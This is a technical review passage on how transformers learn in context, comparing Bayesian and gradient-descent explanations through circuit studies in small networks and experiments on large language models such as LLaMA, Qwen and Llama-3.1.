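Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on a fixed list of ten-state chains. They generated each training sequence of 512 states from one chain on the list. As they varied the number of chains and the training time, the networks passed through four phases, each with its own strategy. A strategy either memorizes the listed chains or generalizes, and it uses either single states or pairs of neighboring states. Park and colleagues call the memorizing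 strategies "retrieval" and the generalizing ones "inference", but note that both are Bayesian, with different priors.

Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and only two training chains. The first chain moves in the direction A → B → C → A with probability 0.8 at each step and the opposite way with probability 0.2. The second chain has these probabilities reversed. For the prompt A, B, C, A, C, A, the four strategies give these probabilities for the next state:

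| Strategy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalize from single states | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Generalize from pairs | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Memorize, using single states | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Memorize, using pairs | 0 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The generalizing strategies count and add one to each count. State A makes up half the prompt, so single-state counting favors it. Pair counting uses only the states that followed A earlier, which were B once and C once. The memorizing strategies infer which chain produced the prompt. Both chains spend a third of their time in each state, so single-state counts can't distinguish them. Pair counts can, because four of the five steps follow the first chain's preferred direction, which makes the prompt 64 times as probable under that chain.

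To find out which strategy a network used, Park and colleagues ran two tests. They shuffled the states in a prompt, which destroys the pairs of consecutive states but keeps how often each state appears. They also checked whether the network's predictions for a new chain were closer to the list of training chains than to a fresh random list of the same length. They then fitted a blend of the four strategies to the network's outputs on training chains, and the same blend predicted its performance on new chains, including the late loss of generalization.

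Making memorization easier delayed the pairwise generalizing strategy. A network with vectors four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before the strategy appeared. With two states per chain instead of ten, it almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

### Tracing the connections

Gibson, Cui and Reddy, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced the four phases and looked for the circuit behind each. Their network had two layers, each with one attention head, and used 64-dimensional vectors. They matched every phase to a Bayes predictor by comparing outputs, then drew the network as a graph with 23 connections between its parts.

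They tested each connection separately by replacing the vector it carries with its average over a batch of 512 prompts, which removes prompt-specific information, and measuring how much the predictions changed. They then cut all but the most important connections at once to see whether the remaining circuit still worked. They also added and removed single connections, which led to a few corrections.

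Each strategy had its own sparse circuit. In the two single-state circuits, the first attention layer averaged over the whole prompt, and feedforward blocks turned the average into a prediction. The generalizing circuit ignored the current state, while the memorizing circuit combined it with the average to look up a stored chain.

### Counting with an induction head

The circuit for generalizing from pairs is an induction head, a two-layer mechanism that researchers had already found in large language models. On the prompt A, B, C, A, C, A it works as follows:

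1. In the first layer, every position attends to the one before it and stores a copy of that state. The second position now holds "B, after A" and the fifth holds "C, after A".
2. In the second layer, the last position, whose state is A, attends to the positions marked "after A", which are the second and the fifth.
3. It averages the states at those positions, which gives half B and half C.
4. The last feedforward block turns this average into probabilities. The exact Bayes predictor gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

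This circuit approximates the Bayes predictor under the true-task prior using only counts, without a list of hypotheses or a posterior over chains. The prior, under which all sets of transition probabilities are equally likely, enters through the extra one added to each count.

Gibson and colleagues use a much smaller attention-only network to explain why the induction head forms abruptly. Attending to the previous position, which copies the state there, and matching states in the second layer each help little without the other. Training could therefore stall at single-state counting, but two weak correlations in the data help it move past that stage. One is that a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which rewards attention to the previous position.

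When the researchers removed this correlation by resampling the second-to-last state, attention to the previous position grew, as the theory predicts, with the square of the training time instead of in proportion to it. The theory also predicts how long the head takes to form as prompts get longer. That prediction held for networks with relative position encodings and plain gradient training but failed for rotary encodings, which the main network uses.

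### Recognizing a stored chain

The circuit for memorizing from pairs starts with the same copying step and then does something else. Gibson and colleagues describe it as encoding, pooling and decoding:

$$\varphi_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

The first feedforward block computes $\lambda$, an embedding of each pair of neighboring states. The second attention layer attends almost evenly to these embeddings and averages them into a task vector $\varphi_n$. The last feedforward block, $\psi$, combines the task vector with the current state $s_n$ and returns the next-state probabilities $\hat\pi_n$.

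For the two example chains, one number per pair would be enough, say +1 for a step in the direction A → B → C → A and −1 for a step the other way. The five pairs in the prompt give +1, +1, +1, −1 and +1, so the task vector is 0.6. This points to the first chain, and since the current state is A, the decoder should give B a probability of about 0.79. (An exact posterior also depends on the number of pairs, which the average alone doesn't record.)

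The embedding has to be nonlinear. If it were the sum of a vector for the earlier state and a vector for the later one, the average would depend only on how often each state occurred, so the two chains would be indistinguishable. This strategy therefore needs a feedforward block between two attention layers. One-layer networks never reached either pairwise phase.

Gibson and colleagues tested the circuit by transplanting task vectors. They ran the network on prompts from one chain, stored the second attention layer's output, and inserted it into a run on prompts from another chain. The predictions then followed the first chain's transition probabilities, applied to the second prompt's current state. In the example, replacing 0.6 with −0.6 should lower the probability of B from 0.79 to 0.21. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy after damaging the circuit, because the transplant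 produced a specific new answer that the researchers could calculate in advance.

They also trained linear decoders on the task vectors. When the list of chains was short enough for the network's width, the decoders identified the chain better than expected if the vectors mainly stored pair frequencies. So the memorizing network holds something like a posterior over tasks, which the generalizing network doesn't need.

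The circuit is harder to isolate in networks trained on 64 or 128 chains. The traced connections performed poorly on their own, and adding individual connections helped only a little, but transplanting the task vector still worked.

### What decides which circuit a network uses

The two thresholds for these networks, at about 94 and about 7,000 chains, have different causes. The lower one reflects a race between circuits, like the one Nguyen and Reddy described. The time an induction head takes to form hardly depends on the number of chains, but memorization slows as that number grows, so with enough chains the induction head forms first. Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold's sharpness with a gate that blends the two circuits, weighting them $\vartheta$ and $1-\vartheta$. Training raises the weight of whichever circuit predicts better, and each circuit's gradients are multiplied by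 its weight. If the memorizing circuit has a weight of 0.9, the other learns at a tenth of its full speed, so a small early lead can become permanent.

To find what limits the network's capacity at the upper threshold, Gibson and colleagues isolated the memorizing circuit in a minimal network that receives the pairs directly, averages their embeddings and decodes the result. They measured how many chains this minimal network could handle before it did no better than the generalizing predictor.

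- Adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference.
- Removing a hidden layer from the decoder cut the limit about tenfold.
- Lengthening the task vector raised the limit roughly exponentially, up to about 100 dimensions, which is the number of possible pairs.

The hard part is therefore turning a task vector into the right transition probabilities. Telling the chains apart is comparatively easy.

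This minimal network can also generalize. With a long list of chains and a task vector of at least about 100 dimensions, it approached the pairwise generalizing predictor without any induction head, because the vector could store the pair frequencies. Different circuits can therefore compute the same Bayes predictor. The same circuit layout can also implement either prior, so knowing the layout isn't enough to tell which prior a network uses.

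### Can generalization last forever?

Researchers disagree about whether a network trained on a finite list of tasks can keep generalizing no matter how long it trains. Raventós and colleagues expect a network past their threshold to settle on ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues think memorization would probably take over eventually at every list length they tried. Gibson and colleagues agree with Wurgaft and colleagues for lists of 94 to about 7,000 chains, but hypothesize that memorization never takes over for longer lists.

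Gibson and colleagues also use a clearer criterion for memorization than the distances to the two predictors. They count memorization as starting when the training loss falls below that of the best generalizing predictor, because a model cannot reach such a low loss without stored knowledge of the chains.

The tasks and networks also differ greatly. An eight-dimensional regression task takes eight numbers to specify, while a ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities. The table compares the storage each list requires with a rough count of each network's weights.

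| Network and event | Weights | Tasks | Weights per stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, eight layers, at the threshold | 1.6 million | 16,000–33,000 | 6–12 |
| Regression, four layers, at the threshold | 0.2 million | 2,000–4,000 | 6–12 |
| Markov chains, memorization becomes partial | 91,000 | about 256 | 4 |
| Markov chains, memorization disappears | 91,000 | about 7,000 | 0.15 |

By this count, the regression threshold is closer to the point where the Markov networks no longer memorize every chain than to the point where they memorize none. So regression networks just past their threshold might still memorize some tasks if trained much longer. The count doesn't establish this, because widening the eight-layer regression network didn't move its threshold.

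The remaining disagreement is about what happens to the advantage of memorizing as the list grows. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the time to memorization depends on $\Delta L$, the difference in loss between the ideal generalizing and memorizing predictors. They allow that this time may approach infinity if the two predictors become nearly identical. But the two still differ in regression near the threshold, where dMMSE has a much lower error than ridge regression on long prompts from training tasks. Gibson and colleagues point instead to the loss that a real network can reach. A network without room for the chains can't achieve the ideal memorizing loss, so its advantage from memorizing may vanish even though the ideal predictor's remains.

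The two accounts fit together if $\Delta L$ stands for the advantage the network can actually reach. Suppose this advantage shrinks in proportion to $7{,}000 - K$, where $K$ is the number of chains. Treating the complexity term as roughly constant, the formula then gives a time to memorization proportional to

$$(7{,}000 - K)^{-1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ the exponent is −2, matching what Gibson and colleagues measured. The assumption is plausible because the share of chains their networks memorized fell roughly linearly with $K$. But neither paper makes this connection, and testing it would require measuring $\alpha$ in the Markov networks.

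Differences in task, scale and measurement can therefore explain much of the dispute. The case for permanent generalization is stronger for the Markov chains than for regression, because the Markov chains have a measured divergence and a possible bottleneck.

### Networks that match an exact posterior

A network can't memorize its training tasks if every sequence has a new task and there are far too many to store. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built tasks of this kind for which the exact posterior can be computed, and called them "Bayesian wind tunnels". They mainly compared the entropy of the network's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty in bits, with the exact value at each position.

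In one task, the prompt reveals a random one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols, one pair at a time. The Bayes predictor spreads its probability evenly over the outputs that haven't appeared yet. After 17 pairs, three outputs remain, so each gets probability 1/3 and the entropy is 1.58 bits. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible mappings, but the network doesn't need to consider each one, because crossing off the used outputs gives the exact answer.

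A harder task is to track a hidden Markov model with five hidden states, whose parameters appear at the start of the prompt. The exact solution updates a probability for each hidden state after every observation. The transformer's entropy error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 observations, the training length, and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. A second transformer of about the same size, which the researchers used to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits at the training length, so the first one's precision depends on details of the set-up.

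Different distributions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions on these two tasks. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior prediction was at most about 0.0008 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In linear regression with three weights and six examples, it was 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 nats for a purely feedforward network of similar size.

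Agarwal and colleagues found that, in the network for the mapping task, removing one attention head in the first layer did more damage than removing any other head. This layer's keys for different symbols point in nearly perpendicular directions, which would let later layers address each symbol separately. Removing any whole layer raised the error more than tenfold. They also trained linear probes to predict the exact posterior entropy from the vectors before and after each part of the network. Feedforward blocks improved the probes' predictions the most, and they conclude that attention mostly routes information while the feedforward blocks do most of the numerical updating.

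This is weaker evidence about the steps than the transplanted task vectors. Entropy is a single number that summarizes a posterior, and a probe can read it without revealing how the network represents the separate hypotheses. Almost any deep network also gets worse when it loses a layer. A test on longer sequences is more informative about the role of attention. The researchers trained a version of the network on the hidden Markov task with no attention in the top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits at 50 observations, so the late attention layers matter for continuing the update beyond the lengths seen in training.

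### Choosing between classes of rules

A Bayesian also has to infer what kind of rule generated the examples. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) tested this with prompts whose rule comes from one of two classes. For instance, the rule might be either a rotation, which adds a fixed number to every input modulo 16, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of the 16 numbers. Suppose the classes are equally likely and the prompt shows 0 → 3 and 5 → 8. The first pair is equally probable under both classes. Given the first, the second is certain under a rotation but has probability 1/15 under an arbitrary mapping, so the probability of a rotation rises to 15/16. A third matching pair raises it to 0.995.

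Transformers came close to the exact answer when one class consisted of involutions, rules that pair up the symbols so that 4 → 9 implies 9 → 4. A network with 2.8 million parameters had an entropy error of 0.01 bits. When the choice was between involutions and rules that cycle through three symbols, the average error in the class probability was below 0.001. Neither class contains the other, so the network couldn't succeed just by preferring the smaller class.

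Rotations were harder because recognizing them takes arithmetic. The entropy error was 0.12 bits when the tokens were numbers. It rose to 1.28 bits when Dalal and colleagues used arbitrary symbols whose meaning changed in every prompt, with a header that gave their order. Enlarging the network to 316 million parameters didn't fix this. The error was only 0.009 bits when the arbitrary symbols kept the same meaning throughout training.

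The exact Bayesian calculation doesn't depend on the labels, because renaming the symbols changes none of the probabilities. The network's failure therefore comes from which computations it learned. One network learned to read the header perfectly when that was its whole task, but a network that had to read the header and then do the arithmetic was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. These diagnostics locate the difficulty by changing the task, but they don't identify the circuit that weighs the two classes when the network succeeds.

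### Where the prior is stored

Feder and Urbanke (2026) suggest that attention and feedforward blocks have separate roles, which fits most of these findings. The Bayes predictor for their sources depends on the prompt only through certain summary statistics, such as counts. Attention can collect these statistics, and the feedforward blocks can learn the function that turns them into a prediction, which depends on the prior. They trained one network on coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. Both networks could use the same counts. On coins of the first kind, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, and the difference between the corresponding exact predictors was 2.290 bits. This comparison covers only outputs, so it is consistent with the proposed roles but doesn't show where in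 the weights each step happens.

The circuits traced in the Markov networks support it more directly, at least for memorization, because the decoder that limits how many chains a network can store is a feedforward block. The induction head is a partial exception because its second attention layer already computes the conditional frequencies, and the prior only adjusts them slightly.

### No gradient descent in these circuits

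None of the traced circuits runs gradient descent on a regression loss. The induction head comes closest, because it makes the same predictions as least squares on one-hot state vectors. Both predict the next state from how often each state has followed the current one, which gives half B and half C in the example. But the head gets these frequencies from one weighted average over matching positions. Unlike the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, it has no running error that later layers reduce. The memorizing circuit compares the prompt with stored tasks, and the proposed mechanism for the mapping task narrows down a set of symbols.

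The tasks behind these circuits are discrete and can be solved directly by counting or lookup, so the circuits aren't evidence against gradient descent in regression networks. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer on Gaussian regression, where the posterior mean is the ridge prediction, but they compared only its outputs with the exact answer, so their result doesn't show how the network computes its predictions.

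## Evidence from large language models

The circuits in the last section come from small networks trained on tasks that researchers designed. A large language model learns from text, so nobody can write down its prior over tasks, and its prompts are sentences instead of pairs of numbers. Researchers have still tried to apply both explanations to large models. To test the gradient-descent explanation, they compared the effect of putting examples in a prompt with the effect of training on them. To test the Bayesian explanation, they fitted a belief-updating formula to a model's answers and searched its internal vectors for signs of uncertainty.

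### Attention rewritten as a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that examples in a prompt work like fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model's weights on a particular task. They removed the softmax from attention and separated the tokens of the examples, $x_i$, from the tokens of the question. For a query vector $q$, the layer's output is then

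$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)^\top\Big)\, q ,$$

where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the key and value matrices and $W_0 q$ is the output without any examples. The examples have the same effect as adding a matrix to $W_0$. Gradient descent on a linear layer also adds a sum of products, each an error signal times an input, and by analogy Dai and colleagues call the vectors $W_V x_i$ "meta-gradients".

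The algebra is correct, but it holds for every linear attention layer, even one with random weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the value matrix computes the error on each example, so the sum is the gradient of a specific loss. Dai and colleagues don't identify a loss that their update reduces. The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* similarly objects that the rearrangement makes every transformer perform gradient descent by definition.

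The case therefore rests on their experiments. They used two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six text-classification datasets, most of them about sentiment. In one condition, the prompt contained up to 32 labeled examples. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same order, with one step per example, and changed only the key and value matrices. They then compared the two conditions in several ways:

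- Of the questions that fine-tuning corrected, the prompt also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.
- They measured how each method changed the attention layers' outputs and computed the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.186 and 0.225, against about zero for random changes.
- The two methods ranked the example tokens by attention in a weakly similar order, with rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.21.

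The first result is weak evidence on some datasets. On movie-review sentences with two labels, the larger model answered 95% of the questions correctly with examples in the prompt, so it would get most of any set of these questions right. Its accuracy was 77% after fine-tuning and 71% with neither examples nor fine-tuning. If the examples in the prompt acted as hidden fine-tuning, they improved accuracy much more than actual fine-tuning did.

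The cosine similarities are above zero, but random changes are a weak baseline. A random change usually makes a model worse, while fine-tuning and examples both make it better. As the forum post points out, any two helpful changes might resemble each other more than they resemble random ones.

### Untrained models score about as high

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the smaller model and found a flaw in the similarity score. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output vector to length 1 before computing the changes. For example, suppose the output without examples is (1, 0, 0), the prompt adds (0, 1.73, 0) to it, and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, 1.73). These changes are perpendicular, so their similarity should be 0. After scaling, the outputs are (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87), and the similarity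 of the changes is 0.25, which is higher than either average in the original experiment. Without the scaling, the average score fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They also introduced a better control, a network with random weights. An untrained network can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows must come from the architecture or the measure. The table averages their scores over the five datasets for which they report this control. Its last column compares the changes in the attention weights, and this comparison also avoids the distortion in the original measure.

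| Network | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings, other layers random | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

On average, the trained and untrained models scored the same for attention outputs, but the trained model scored higher for attention weights, mostly because of two of the five datasets. Deutch and colleagues' summary that untrained models do at least as well is therefore too strong for attention weights. All of these scores are low.

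There is also a structural reason to doubt that a forward pass imitates fine-tuning. In a forward pass, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient for a layer also depends on the layers above it. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a variant of fine-tuning in which each layer predicts the next word itself and is updated using only the error of that prediction. The average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights. They could not rule out that the increase came from side effects, such as the variant's much larger gradients.

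Dai and colleagues use "gradient descent" to mean a change to the language model's own weights, with a gradient that runs through billions of parameters, while von Oswald and colleagues use it to mean a change to a small model, such as a single weight vector, that the network represents in its activations. Deutch and colleagues' results count against the claim that in-context learning is gradient descent in the first sense, but they don't bear on the second.

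### Comparing outputs in LLaMA

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested both claims on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, with one to eight examples from four datasets. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer, where they guessed a small internal model might be. After 200 passes over the examples, they compared the fine-tuned model's accuracy and ten most probable next words with those of the original model given the examples in its prompt.

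Prompting gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning in most settings. The ten most probable words also overlapped more between two orderings of the same prompt examples than between the prompt and any fine-tuned model. Shen and colleagues conclude that the two processes probably work differently. But they also compared fine-tuned models that differed in learning rate and training time, and most of those pairs had little overlap too. Low overlap therefore can't show that in-context learning differs from gradient descent. They also acknowledge that they could not search every part of the model for a hidden learner.

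Their argument about the order of examples is more general. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, while language models are sensitive to the order of examples in the prompt. When LLaMA was given eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its next-word probabilities varied more across orders than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning took one example at a time.

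However, a language model could run von Oswald's algorithm and still be sensitive to order, because its tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. Take the examples (1, 1.0) and (2, 1.5) again, with a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.1. The first layer predicts 1.2 in either order. It also updates the error stored with each example, and these errors depend on the order because the first example can't attend to the second. After two layers the prediction is 1.89 in the original order and 1.92 in the reverse order, compared with 1.8 if every token could attend to all the others. Order sensitivity therefore rules out exact batch gradient descent but not an approximate version that works from left to right. Order sensitivity is equally strong evidence against the exact Bayes predictor, which also ignores order.

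Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's weights with von Oswald's hand-built ones. At LLaMA's size, the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's are far less sparse. This is weak evidence, because rotating the coordinates of a network's vectors fills such a matrix with nonzero numbers without changing what the layer computes.

### Recognizing a task or learning one

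A more basic objection is that researchers train the small regression networks on exactly the kind of problem they later test, whereas language models learn to predict text and acquire in-context learning as a by-product. Proving that some weights would run gradient descent on number pairs therefore does little to show which weights training on text produces.

The forum post adds that ordinary prompts pose a different kind of problem. For example, a prompt might list the capitals of France, England and Spain and then ask for the capital of Germany. The model has already learned that the answer is Berlin. Without the examples, the text could continue with the answer, another question or a joke, and the examples resolve this ambiguity. A regression prompt has no such ambiguity, but its answer is new. It's also unclear how gradient descent would apply to the question about Germany, since one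 would first have to specify which numbers the model adjusts and what error it reduces.

This fits the Bayesian explanation more naturally, as does the Einstein and Gandhi prompt of Xie, Liang and colleagues. But language models also handle prompts that contradict what they learned in training, for example when the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" are swapped. In such prompts, the examples have to do more than identify a familiar task.

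### Examples as evidence, steering as a change of prior

The most detailed Bayesian test on language models is by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether various statements were something it would say. The prompt first showed up to 128 such questions, answered as a person with a certain character would answer them. The five characters, or domains, were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Without examples, the model rarely answers in character, but with enough of them it nearly always does.

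They combined the examples with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state at one layer. To find the vector, they averaged the model's internal states over answers that fit the character and subtracted the average over answers that don't. They then added $m$ times this vector while the model read the prompt. A negative $m$ steers the model away from the character.

In their account, the model weighs two hypotheses, that it should answer in character or that it shouldn't. Examples change the likelihood, and steering changes the prior. With $N$ examples, the log odds in favor of the character are

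$$a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the prior without steering and $a$ is the strength of the steering vector. This is nearly the formula that Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues fitted to small networks, with examples in place of training steps. To see how it works, take the made-up values $a = 2$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the probability of an in-character answer is 0.002 with no examples, 0.12 with 16, 0.50 with 36 and 0.88 with 64, which is an S-shaped curve in $\sqrt N$. Steering with $m = 1$ moves the halfway point from 36 examples to 16, and steering with $m = -1$ moves it to 64.

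Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers in each domain and predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit. Across the five domains, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior, and the predicted halfway points had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones. The fit was about as good for two models of similar size from other companies and for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which needed only a few examples. It was also good for swapped sentiment labels (0.96) but weaker for characters that the model adopts readily, such as one interested in science (0.87).

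The formula applies only to a moderate range of steering strengths, because very strong steering pushes the answers to even odds however many examples the prompt contains. In one smaller model, steering had no clear effect. The formula describes averages over 100 random prompts per condition better than it describes single answers.

The good fit is evidence that the effects of examples and steering add up on the scale of log odds, which was not guaranteed. But it is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference, for three reasons. First, the prior $b$ is a fitted number, so the usual objection to freely chosen priors applies, although the same value has to fit every prompt length. Second, a Bayesian who counts each example equally would have $\alpha = 0$, and the discount for later examples comes from earlier observations of language models, not from Bayes' rule. Third, these effects would also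 add up under gradient descent. A learner that moves a little with each example has a starting point in place of a prior, and steering could shift that starting point. The 2025 experiment in which two language models improved when given initial guesses is ambiguous in the same way.

Ordinary text is harder still to study, because nobody can say how much evidence a sentence provides. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had a language model read stories and rate after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far. Linear probes could predict the ratings from the model's internal vectors, and steering those vectors shifted the ratings in the expected direction. The researchers interpret these results as belief updating, but note that evidence accumulates too differently from text to text to model directly. Without a likelihood, the ratings can't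 be compared with an exact posterior.

### Comparing language models with a known posterior

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, who built the "Bayesian wind tunnels", looked for the same internal patterns in public language models in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025). Each prompt contained between zero and eight statements such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word. To get an exact posterior, they assumed that the share of positive words was unknown, with every share equally likely beforehand, and that labels were right 90% of the time. They compared the entropy of each model's prediction with the Bayesian value.

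| Model | Average error in bits | Correlation of main internal direction with Bayesian entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Phi-2 | 0.31 | about 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36 | about 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.44 | about 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.59 | 0.03 |

The last column covers the direction in which the final layer's vectors vary most. In four of the models, a vector's position along this direction follows the Bayesian entropy fairly closely. Replacing the words with random tokens preserved the pattern, while shuffling the labels largely removed it. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values through a narrow bottleneck, doesn't show the pattern.

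The errors in the middle column are large for this task. Even after eight statements all labeled "positive", the exact probability that the next label is positive is only 0.81, which gives an entropy of 0.70 bits. With fewer statements or mixed labels, the entropy is closer to its maximum of 1 bit. If the reference is the entropy of that next label, a model that ignored the examples and always gave even odds would be off by at most about 0.12 bits on average, half the error of the best model here. The reference is also questionable because it treats "happy is positive" and "sad is positive" as equally likely, while a language model has already learned what the words mean. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that language models compute true posteriors for natural language. They stress the matching trends, which are the stronger evidence.

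Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether Pythia-410M uses the direction that follows its uncertainty. When they removed it from five layers at once, the correlation between the position along it and the model's entropy dropped from 0.27 to 0.07, but the match with the Bayesian values changed by less than 1%. Removing a random direction improved the match slightly. So the direction reflects the model's uncertainty but isn't necessary for computing it, as they also conclude.

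### What a decisive test would need

The gradient-descent comparisons depend on the similarity measure, and the Bayesian fits depend on the models' outputs and on priors that the researchers fitted or assumed. A better test would use prompts for which the two explanations predict different answers.

Prompts whose examples contradict each other would be a promising test of the formula. In the persona experiments every example fit the character, so they did not test the part of the formula that handles contrary examples. That part counts contrary examples against matching ones. With the made-up values above, replacing six of 36 matching examples with contrary ones should lower the probability from 0.50 to 0.12, regardless of where the six appear in the prompt.

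If the model instead adjusts the log odds by gradient descent, one example at a time, each step is proportional to the error. When the model already gives the character a probability of 0.9, another matching example has an error of 0.1 and a contrary one has an error of 0.9, so the contrary one moves the log odds nine times as far. Six contrary examples at the end of the prompt would therefore matter much more than six at the beginning, when the model already assigns such answers a high probability. A language model might give more weight to recent text for unrelated reasons, so the difference would have to match the gradient descent prediction in size as well as direction.

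To make such predictions, supporters of the gradient descent account would first have to specify which quantities the model adjusts, what loss it reduces, where it stores the result, and on which prompts it does this, as the forum post asks. Supporters of the Bayesian account would have to fix the prior and the weight of each example before predicting the answers to new prompts.

The controls matter as much as the predictions. An untrained network should fail the test, and two runs of the same algorithm should pass it. Shen and colleagues' overlap measure failed this second control for fine-tuning. Researchers would also have to change an intermediate result inside the model, such as a stored error, and check that the answer shifts by the predicted amount.
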